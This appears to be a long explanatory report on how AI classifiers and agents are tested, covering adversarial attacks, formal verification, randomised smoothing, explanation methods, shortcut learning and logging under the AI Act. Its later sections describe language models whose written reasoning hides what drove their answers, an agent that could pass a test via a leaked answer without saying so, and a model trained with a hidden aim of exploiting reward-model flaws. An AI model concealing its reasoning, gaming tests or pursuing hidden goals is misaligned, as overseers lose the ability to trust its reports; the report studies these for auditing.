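Both defences that did not rely on masking used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. One kept 47% accuracy for changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value, and the other kept 15% for changes of up to 0.015, though these figures are also upper bounds on worst-case accuracy.

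Developers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, or searches designed for a particular defence. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no developers did this in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. The team chose 13 defences from leading conferences and, using existing techniques, still reduced the accuracy of all 13 well below the published figures, in most cases to that of an undefended network. Many developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence and had not adapted it to their own.

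The team picked the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. But no single attack would have worked against them all, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of testing. A standard set of attacks may therefore give a much higher upper bound for an unusual defence than for an ordinary network. In 2025 a team that included Carlini and Tramèr reported a similar pattern for published defences of language models.

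ISO/IEC's draft standard on statistical tests has only a short clause on adversarial robustness, which it defines by the share of inputs the system misclassifies when changes to them stay within a fixed maximum. The clause lists projected gradient descent and a one-step method among the ways to produce these changes. It has no instruction to adapt the search to the system. Two laboratories could follow the clause and report very different figures for the same classifier, depending on how hard each searched.

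### Proving that no change works

Formal verification uses a calculation that covers all the permitted changes at once. Take a made-up network that looks at two pixel values, a and b. Both are 0.5 in the tested image, and each may change by up to 0.1. The network has two neurons,

h₁ = max(0, a − b) and h₂ = max(0, b − a)

and labels the image "mole" as long as its score, 0.3 − h₁ − h₂, is above zero. A verifier works forwards from the inputs:

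1. Both pixel values lie between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. Their difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The score therefore lies between 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1 and 0.3.

The lower limit is below zero, so this calculation doesn't prove that the label is safe. The label is safe, though, because the two neurons can never be positive together. The calculation didn't account for this because it treated them separately. The verifier can include this fact by splitting the problem into two cases. If a is at least as large as b, then h₂ is 0, and if b is larger, then h₁ is 0. The score is at least 0.1 in both cases, and they cover every possibility, so this proves that the label is safe.

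Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks. Twenty such neurons could require more than a million cases, so verifiers try to get tight limits first. The ranges in the example form a box around the possible values. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) also describes zonotopes and polyhedra, shapes that can track some connections between values but take more work to calculate. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes a tool that starts with such limits and, if they are inconclusive, uses them to set up an exact calculation.

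Like other stability tests, a proof of this kind doesn't need the correct label and doesn't show that the answer is right. A clinic could in principle run a verifier on a new patient's photograph before anyone knows the diagnosis.

The international standard for these methods is ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023. ISO/IEC's later draft explains that formal methods require testers to specify the expected response in detail before the assessment starts, whereas some statistical tests can leave it implicit in the choice of data. The testers also have to set limits on the inputs. A hospital that wants to verify that its classifier copes with "poor lighting" therefore has to ask something more precise, such as whether the label stays "melanoma" when every pixel value falls by any amount up to 0.05. The draft also refers readers to the 2023 standard for the effects of changing a network's arithmetic, which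 can happen when a developer moves the network to different hardware.

### What verifiers can handle

In the main part of the 2026 verification competition, 13 verifiers worked on 3,373 questions about particular networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This isn't a general success rate, because the people who proposed the questions chose networks and time limits that verifiers had some chance of handling. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 questions about networks like the two compared above.

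The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million weights. It accounted for only 18 questions, and some of those allowed changes to only one pixel. The competition also included two small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Their designers used few layers because transformers are hard to verify. These transformers had at most 76,000 weights and classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Large language models have billions of weights, so no tool in the competition comes close to verifying a customer-service agent.

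*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reported successful analyses of networks with up to a million neurons, so size isn't the only obstacle to a proof. Much also depends on how large a change to the input the proof must cover, and on whether developers trained the network in a way that makes proofs easier.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples from eight of the 13 tools. The winner had one such error, and an unfinished tool with a late bug had 955. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions, so the organisers include some artificial networks whose answers are known in advance, and others with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find.

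Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so when two scores are almost equal, a network can give a different label from the one it would give under exact arithmetic. The organisers deal with this by running every counterexample on one fixed software setup. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results repeatable without settling which answer is right. In the longer term, they want each tool to produce a proof that others can check. Such proofs would be useful for tools like this year's runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant.

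### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for much larger networks because the tester only has to run the network, not analyse its weights. It turns the network into a new classifier that looks at many noisy copies of an image and gives the most common label:

1. Make copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
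2. Run the network on the copies and note the most common label.
3. Make a new, larger set of noisy copies and count how many get that label. From the count, calculate a lower confidence limit p for the label's true share.
4. If p is above one half, the new classifier keeps its label for every change with a Euclidean distance below the certified radius:

certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9, it is 1.28. If p is one half or less, the classifier gives no guarantee.

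Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this formula in 2019. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and the proof shows that the worst case for a given p is a flat border beyond which the network gives a different label. If the border is at distance t from the image, the share of the cloud on the near side is Φ(t ÷ σ), so a share of p means that t = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). If a change moves the centre of the cloud by less than t, more than half of the cloud is still on the near side and the most common label stays the same. For any other arrangement with the same p, the most common label also stays the same under any change smaller than t.

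With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32. Using more copies increases the radius only slowly. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, the rule of three gives p = 0.9997 and a radius of 0.86. With a million copies, all given the same label, the radius would be 1.13.

The guarantee comes from a sample, so it has a small chance of being wrong, 5% for each image in these examples. It also covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and a clinic that uses the smoothed classifier has to run the network many times for each photograph. With a larger σ, the guarantee can cover larger changes, but the noise also hides details that the network needs for a correct diagnosis.

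### Small distances and real changes

In a photograph with 150,528 values, a certified radius of 0.32 allows every value to change by only about 0.0008, a fifth of one brightness step. If a slightly brighter lamp raised every value by 0.05, a doctor would hardly notice, but the Euclidean distance would be 19.4, sixty times the certified radius. A slight rotation can also produce a large distance because it changes many pixel values.

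Protection against one kind of small change may not extend to another. Athalye and colleagues note that training a network only on adversarial examples in which no single input value changes much gives it limited robustness to examples that are close to the original by other measures of distance.

Small distances are still useful because they are precise, so two laboratories can test the same claim, and because they suit situations where an attacker wants to alter an image without anyone noticing. A classifier has a weakness if its label changes when no pixel value moves by more than one step, even if its accuracy is high. But this weakness matters less to a clinic that faces no attackers.

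Some competition questions describe realistic changes more directly. One set covers movements of a camera in a room, but only tiny ones, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Each pixel also has its own range of values, so the proof has to cover combinations that no camera would produce. Another set uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. A proof covers every version this network can generate within the limits, but real handwriting may slant in ways the network never learned.

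Text is harder because words, unlike numbers, can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. For one set of questions, researchers reworded sentences, turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the results. A verifier then checked that a small classifier gave every point in the box the same label. Many points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording the researchers didn't think of could lie outside it. The tests with changed lighting for a skin-cancer classifier, or with reworded requests for a customer-service agent, are therefore still necessary even where a proof is available.

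### The extreme-value score

ISO/IEC's draft describes another method, which estimates the smallest change that could alter a network's decision. The description matches CLEVER, a score that Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, but the draft cites a paper that proposes a different score.

CLEVER starts from a sound piece of mathematics. Let g be the lead of the predicted label's score over the score of a rival label, and let L be the steepest rate at which this lead can fall anywhere within a distance R of the image. The rival cannot overtake within a distance of

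min(g ÷ L, R)

If the lead is 2 and falls by at most 10 per unit of distance, the label is safe up to a distance of 0.2, as long as R is at least that large. The maximum steepness, L, is hard to find. CLEVER measures the steepness at batches of random points near the image, takes the highest value from each batch, and estimates the true maximum using extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. If the random points miss a small steep region and the estimate is 4 instead of 10, the score is 0.5, even though the label could change at distances beyond 0.2.

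Goodfellow (2018) summed up the problem in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*: "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His main counterexample adds a rounding step with 255 levels to a fragile network. The step barely affects the network's answers, but it makes the gradient zero at almost every point, so CLEVER gives the network an excellent score, as if its output were constant. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with sudden jumps, but Goodfellow showed that replacing the jumps with very steep ramps causes the same failure. He also warned that rounding inside a computer can cause it unintentionally, without alerting the user.

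Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they had designed the score for developers who know how their network processes its input. Such a developer can leave the rounding step out of the gradient calculation, as Athalye and colleagues had done. Weng and Zhang's team tried this on a 121-layer image classifier with 100 photographs. The masking defences did not raise the average score for the most likely wrong label, which was 0.142 without any defence, 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with image compression. An attack search on the same photographs needed an average change of 0.206, so the scores were at least low enough to be plausible lower bounds.

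The reply deals with masking that the tester knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that users who recognise the problem may be able to correct for it, but he was concerned about users who don't. Average scores below the attack distance also don't show that the score is a valid lower bound for each image. Weng and colleagues describe CLEVER as an estimate, so a tester should not treat an image's score as proof that it is safe.

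The draft advises testers to use such scores only to compare models, not as an absolute measure of robustness. That avoids the most serious misuse, but a comparison can go wrong in the same way. If one of two equally fragile classifiers rounds its input and the tester doesn't correct for it, that classifier will get the better score. Testers should check both classifiers for signs of masking before ranking them.

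## Using explanations to check why a system passed

A classifier can rely on something irrelevant and still score well, and even come with a proof that small changes to its input won't alter its labels. For example, dermatologists sometimes lay a small ruler beside a worrying lesion. In a made-up test set, 160 of 200 melanomas have a ruler next to them, but only 80 of 800 moles do. A classifier that looks only for the ruler would label 880 of the 1,000 images (88%) correctly. Testing on images held out from training doesn't reveal the problem, because rulers appear in those images in the same pattern. In a clinic that doesn't use rulers, this classifier would miss every melanoma.

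A melanoma classifier that relies on rulers in the photos is using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but has no dependable connection to the task. Testers hope to rule out shortcuts by looking for explanations of a classifier's outputs. If an explanation indicates that the classifier relies on the lesion's border and colour, they have some reason to expect similar results for new patients. This assumes that the explanation is correct, and that border and colour will indicate melanoma in a new clinic as they did in the test.

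### Kinds of explanation

Testers can draw on four kinds of evidence about why a system gave an output:

- Feature attribution gives each part of an input a number for its influence on the output. For an image, software usually displays these numbers as a heatmap, also called a saliency map. The simplest heatmaps use the gradient, as attack searches do.
- A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the classifier might have answered "mole" if the lesion had had an even border.
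- Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. The customer-service agent might write that an order is 12 days old and therefore qualifies for a refund.
- Researchers can also study a network's internal components. They look for patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a ruler, and then alter the pattern to see whether the output changes.

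### Source tags on photographs of horses

Researchers often call reliance on a shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioners' faces and could not answer without seeing them.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a similar case among image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. They compared a deep network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test scores on several categories, including horses. The team used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model to divide its output score among the pixels, and displayed each pixel's share in a heatmap. The deep network's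 heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. The older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

The team checked this by editing photographs. Removing the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" prediction but hardly affected the deep network's. When they added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its prediction from "car" to "horse".

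Inspecting heatmaps one by one takes too long for a large collection, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar heatmaps. For the older classifier, the program separated the horse photographs into four groups. One group showed a horse and rider, another showed hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two showed tags, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures.

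The program also found a shortcut in the deep network, which recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that software had added to make each picture square. This padding was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. People had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing the shortcut. *Ensuring medical AI safety* points out that grouping heatmaps in this way works only for shortcuts with a well-defined location in the image, so the method would be better at finding a ruler than a slight colour cast over the whole photograph.

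### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research teams reported that neural networks could accurately detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they had learned. The positive examples came from a collection of 408 X-rays, many cropped from scientific publications. The negative examples came from 112,120 X-rays taken at a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore separated positive from negative cases.

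The networks did very well on held-out X-rays from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler models lost just as much. To test whether the Spanish patients simply had fewer visible signs of the disease, the team counted only cases in which a radiologist had noted such signs, and the gap remained.

Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the image edges, the shoulders, and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Factors this large partly reflect how extreme a network's probabilities can be, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of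 these swaps raised the negative X-ray's odds more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive X-ray's odds more.

The team also used a form of counterfactual explanation, training additional networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed lung brightness, which is medically relevant, but also often added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered X-rays the opposite label.

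Testing at another hospital would not have revealed all the shortcuts. A network can also recognise a patient's sex, or the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, at a new hospital. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, the external score will be better than it should be. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainability should be a prerequisite for clinical use. But their strongest evidence came from swapping the markers, which needs no explanation method once someone suspects that the markers matter. The heatmaps were useful because they led the team to suspect this.

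Testers can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a detector can tell a collection's positive X-rays from its negative ones, models trained on that collection could use the same shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three curated by medical professionals. A collection in which the detectors find nothing may still contain shortcuts that no detector was built to find.

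### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

A heatmap that outlines a bird is weak evidence that a network has recognised the bird, because an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines, produces a similar picture without using the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned.

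One test replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. The other trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. A heatmap that explains how the original network works should look very different after either change.

Randomising the network's weights changed the heatmaps from the plain gradient and from a method called GradCAM, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. Randomising several layers scrambled its numbers for and against the label but left the bird's outline visible, so someone judging by eye could easily have accepted a heatmap from a network with randomised layers.

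The results also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation test on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version. Guided Backpropagation's earlier failure may therefore have been partly due to pictures that contained little besides the object. Passing only shows that a heatmap depends on the network's weights, and the heatmap could still misrepresent what the network does.

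### Shortcuts nobody suspects

A tester usually doesn't know in advance which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images from other classes switched the model's answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

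When an image contained the tag, heatmaps highlighted it for models that relied on it, but often also for models that ignored it. For hand X-rays, the team compared the heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a scale on which 1 means identical. Heatmaps from the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for models that relied on the tag and between 0.46 and 0.61 for models that did not. All four methods had trouble with the blurred background.

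The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The ratings ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut:

| What participants saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
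| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made uninformed participants more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Only informed participants who saw concept scores rejected it. These scores measure how much a model depends on features that the user names, so somebody has to think of the shortcut first. Some of the caution was probably general doubt. Uninformed participants who saw influential training images also gave a sound classifier a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions.

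Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered shortcuts that nobody had suspected, helped by heatmaps that covered a whole collection, including the tagged photographs. In one of the 2022 measurements, by contrast, the simulated tester had only images without the shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares models with and without a shortcut and argues that some methods may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. A tester with only one model can't make that comparison, but can run explanations on both the training and test images and group the results.

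### What counts as influence

Explanation methods can also disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a classifier gives the score max(x₁, x₂), where x₁ is 1 if a lesion has an irregular border and x₂ is 1 if the photograph includes a ruler. The score is 0 at the baseline, where neither feature is present, and 1 for a photograph with both.

One way to measure influence is to remove each feature in turn. The score stays at 1 when either the ruler or the border is removed, because the other feature is enough to produce it. This method therefore assigns no influence to either feature, although the classifier uses only these two.

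Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share gains among partners, give a different answer. They average what a feature adds over every order in which the features could arrive. With two features, the value for the ruler is

½ × [f(0, 1) − f(0, 0)] + ½ × [f(1, 1) − f(1, 0)] = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

The border also gets one half, and the two values add up to the whole difference from the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness. Here the Shapley values correctly indicate that the ruler matters, but they don't show what would happen without it, because other rules produce the same values:

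| Rule for the score | Score with both features | Score without the ruler | Shapley value of the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Average of the two | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result. It applies to every attribution method that is complete and also linear, which means that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's credit depends only on its own effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, there are always two that get the same attribution for a feature but respond differently when that feature changes slightly. A tester who tries to infer the response from the attribution alone is therefore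 limited by

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where each term is the tester's success rate on the least favourable model. Guessing at random also gives a sum of 1.

The theorem covers the worst case, so explanation methods might work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on networks they trained with eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing when used to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. On tabular data, simpler methods such as the plain gradient could do better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the team treated single pixels as features, and a tester is more likely to ask about an object such as a ruler. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) has a more hopeful result for methods that assign credit to groups of features.

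Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on changed inputs. To test for the ruler shortcut, a clinic could edit the ruler out of some photographs and add it to others. It needs to do both because, with the rule max(x₁, x₂), removing the ruler from a photograph of an irregular lesion changes nothing, but adding it to a photograph of a harmless mole raises the score from 0 to 1. The edits also have to look natural, because a smudge where the ruler used to be could affect the output too. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes work that uses generative models to create versions of a brain scan that differ in the patient's demographic traits.

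### When explanation methods disagree

Explanation methods often disagree in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

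The team then compared six explanation methods. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. On photographs, two methods that rank larger patches of the image had a correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages heatmaps over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of only 0.001 when they ranked individual pixels. An auditor could therefore reach different conclusions about the same classifier depending on the method.

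Krishna and colleagues also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. A provider could therefore try several methods and publish the most reassuring heatmaps. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. That would make choosing a method easier, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

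Human judgement is another source of error. The ISO/IEC draft on statistical tests notes that a person has to interpret each result, and that generalising from these interpretations amplifies that person's bias. It also warns that findings about one input may not apply to others. Sampling adds further uncertainty. If a tester checks heatmaps for 50 randomly chosen photographs and none highlights a ruler, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% for the share of photographs in which the heatmap would highlight one. Even this limit assumes that the tester would notice every highlighted ruler.

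### What written reasoning leaves out

A language model's written reasoning is easier to read than a heatmap, but it may leave out what determined the answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it accurately reports what influenced the output. To test this, they can ask the model the same question without and then with a hint, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

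In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Richard Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with published weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. When the hint was the user's opinion, they acknowledged it 53.9% of the time on average. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did.

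These percentages depend heavily on the method used to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for key phrases classed 74.4% as faithful, and combining that search with a panel of language models raised the figure to 82.6%. The figure fell to 69.7% with a single, stricter language model, which required the reasoning to treat the hint as something that affected the answer. For one of the tested models, the results from the stricter judge and the panel differed by 30.6 percentage points. This makes it hard to tell whether the newer models are more faithful than those Chen and colleagues tested.

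Chance may also lower the rates. The number of runs Young reports implies one run per question without a hint and one with each hint. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. In those cases, a model that didn't mention the hint would not have left anything out.

Models also give unfaithful reasoning without artificial, planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on ordinary benchmarks. If a model answers "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, and justifies each answer with different arguments, those arguments can't be what determined its answers. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

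Testers can also insert a mistake into the model's written reasoning and see whether it affects what follows. If the model reaches the same answer anyway, the written steps probably weren't needed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this method and finds that the role of the written steps depends on how hard the task is. A tester therefore can't assume that reasoning which matters on hard refund disputes also matters on simple ones.

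Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. If a customer-service agent writes that it will skip the confirmation step to save time, the shop has found a fault, but it learns much less if the agent writes no such thing. Young cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An agent might similarly pass a test because the test software accidentally revealed the answer, and never mention it. The shop also needs to keep the full reasoning, because in Young's keyword count about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers.

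Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer as a failure if it follows invalid reasoning. They would count it as a success when a system notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person. This rule makes sense for a system that will face new cases, since a lucky answer may not recur. But it can't detect a system that writes sound reasoning and reaches its answer some other way.

### Looking inside the network

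Studying a model's internal components could help with this problem because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. It can also reveal features that a heatmap of the input would miss. *Ensuring medical AI safety* describes calculating relevance scores for a network's inner layers, where testers can examine its behaviour at different levels of abstraction.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim of exploiting known flaws in the systems that score models during training. Four teams who didn't know the aim then tried to find it. Three succeeded, using a mixture of internal features, ordinary questioning and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The trial shows that access beyond conversation can help an audit, but not how much of the help came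 from internal features and how much from the training data. The auditors also knew there was something to find, which made their task easier than inspecting a model that may have no hidden aim.

An internal feature needs the same kind of check as a heatmap, because a name that fits a pattern of activity on 20 example images may not fit it on the next 20. If a pattern seems to represent "ruler", testers should suppress it and see whether the classifier stops flagging moles with rulers.

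### Whether reliability needs an explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build readable models for high-stakes settings instead of trying to explain opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that an explanation that matched a model on every input would be equivalent to the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong on some inputs, and its reader can't tell which. A readable model avoids this problem because it doesn't need a separate explanation.

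Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, especially when the data is a table of meaningful facts such as age and number of previous offences. When many models fit the data about equally well, a simple one is likely to be among them. A short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether defendants would reoffend about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system used in US courts.

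A readable model can also learn a shortcut, but people are more likely to notice it. In the 1990s, a readable model for pneumonia patients took asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma patients in the data had died less often because hospitals treated them more intensively. A doctor who followed the model might have sent such patients home. The argument for readable models is harder to apply to photographs, where deep networks have a larger advantage. Some networks show which stored example a lesion resembles, but nobody can read the network that measures the resemblance.

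In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses examples from medicine to argue the opposite, that careful evidence of accuracy in a specified use should count for more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium for mood disorders without a full explanation of its effects. Some treatments based on convincing theories have turned out to be useless or harmful. The randomisation tests and the conflicting heatmaps support part of London's argument, because they show how easily an explanation can be convincing but wrong.

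A successful trial of a classifier at one hospital is weaker evidence about the next hospital than a successful drug trial would be, because the biology that makes aspirin work is much the same everywhere, while cameras, markers and the use of rulers vary. London could accept this and require a new trial wherever conditions differ in ways that matter, but it is hard to judge which differences matter without some idea of what the classifier relies on.

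In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek argue that people can be justified in trusting a result if it comes from a process that reliably gives correct ones. Their paper is about computer simulations, which also have too many steps for anyone to follow. As evidence of reliability, they name verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. This approach has the advantage of combining a test result with evidence from before the test, such as the record of similar classifiers.

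It is hard to decide which process has to be reliable, because the same system can be described as "deep networks for skin images", "this company's classifiers" or "this version with this camera", and these may have very different records. A classifier also has only its training data to support it, while a simulation of airflow rests on equations that physicists have tested separately.

The disagreement matters most when a classifier has done well in a trial at the clinic that wants to use it, but its heatmaps make no sense to dermatologists. On Rudin's argument, the clinic should look for a readable model that does nearly as well. On London's, it should use the classifier for the purpose the trial covered. On Durán and Formanek's approach, it should ask how the developers built and checked the classifier, and how earlier versions have performed. Whichever argument it accepts, the clinic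 has good reason to investigate the strange heatmaps by editing the highlighted features in a few hundred photographs before it relies on the trial result.

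## Tracing a result to the system tested, and a failure to its cause

A clinic that wants to investigate a strange heatmap needs the version of the classifier that took part in the trial. If the provider has updated the classifier since then, the clinic's edited photographs will show how the new version behaves and may reveal little about the one with the good result. The clinic therefore needs the trial to be traceable, a word with three meanings that people often confuse:

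- From records, someone can reconstruct which system produced a result and what it did.
- A series of comparisons links a measurement to a recognised reference, such as the kilogram.
- Someone can follow an output back to its cause, such as a faulty component or particular training examples.

A hospital may know exactly which software version scored 91%, yet have no reference to check that figure against and no idea why the classifier missed a particular melanoma. In *Metrological Traceability*, a NIST guide, Possolo, Bruce and Watters (2021) prefer the full term "metrological traceability" whenever a reader might take "traceability" to mean an item's history. Even specialists in metrology, the science of measurement, use "traceability" alone for both meanings. For example, in *Strategic Research Agenda 2023*, a plan by European metrology institutes, Heidenreich, Bär and colleagues (2026)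 use it for chains of calibrations and for keeping track of data and software.

### Records for repeating a test

To repeat a test of a customer-service agent, a tester needs much more than the name of the model:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | A provider can change the model behind an unchanged product name |
| Prompt and shop policy | The agent's behaviour depends on their wording |
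| Scaffold and tools | The same model can score very differently in another scaffold |
| Tasks, answer key and starting database | Benchmarks such as τ-bench exist in original and corrected versions |
| Temperature, retry limits and number of runs | A lower temperature can lower the score |
| Model and instructions for the simulated customer | A more patient customer may rescue a failing agent |
| Grading program, or judge model and its instructions | Another judge may reach different verdicts |
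| Full transcripts and final databases | Others can grade the runs again without repeating them |

Even with all of this, a second run will rarely match the first word for word, but the scores should agree within their margins of error. Transcripts and final databases are especially useful when somebody finds a mistake in the answer key, because testers can use them to rescore old runs.

### Article 12 and the draft logging standard

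Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot situations in which the system might present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also support monitoring, both by the provider after the system goes on the market and by the organisation that uses it. Articles 19 and 26 require the logs to be kept for at least six months.

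Under a July 2026 amendment, Article 12 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The skin-cancer classifier would normally belong to the second group. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, so a shop would keep a log for its own purposes.

The online guide *Record-keeping* notes that the Act does not specify which data to record. *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), a draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), would add some detail. CEN sent the draft out for comment in May 2026 and lists publication for May 2027, so the wording may still change.

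The draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. So if an agent promises a refund but the payment system never receives the order, the missing payment is an event. Providers have to decide how much traceability they need based on the harm that could result. If the harm is irreversible, they have to keep logs long enough to identify and attribute it. For example, a missed melanoma may be discovered only after a year, and a provider that kept logs for the six-month minimum would have deleted the relevant entry by then.

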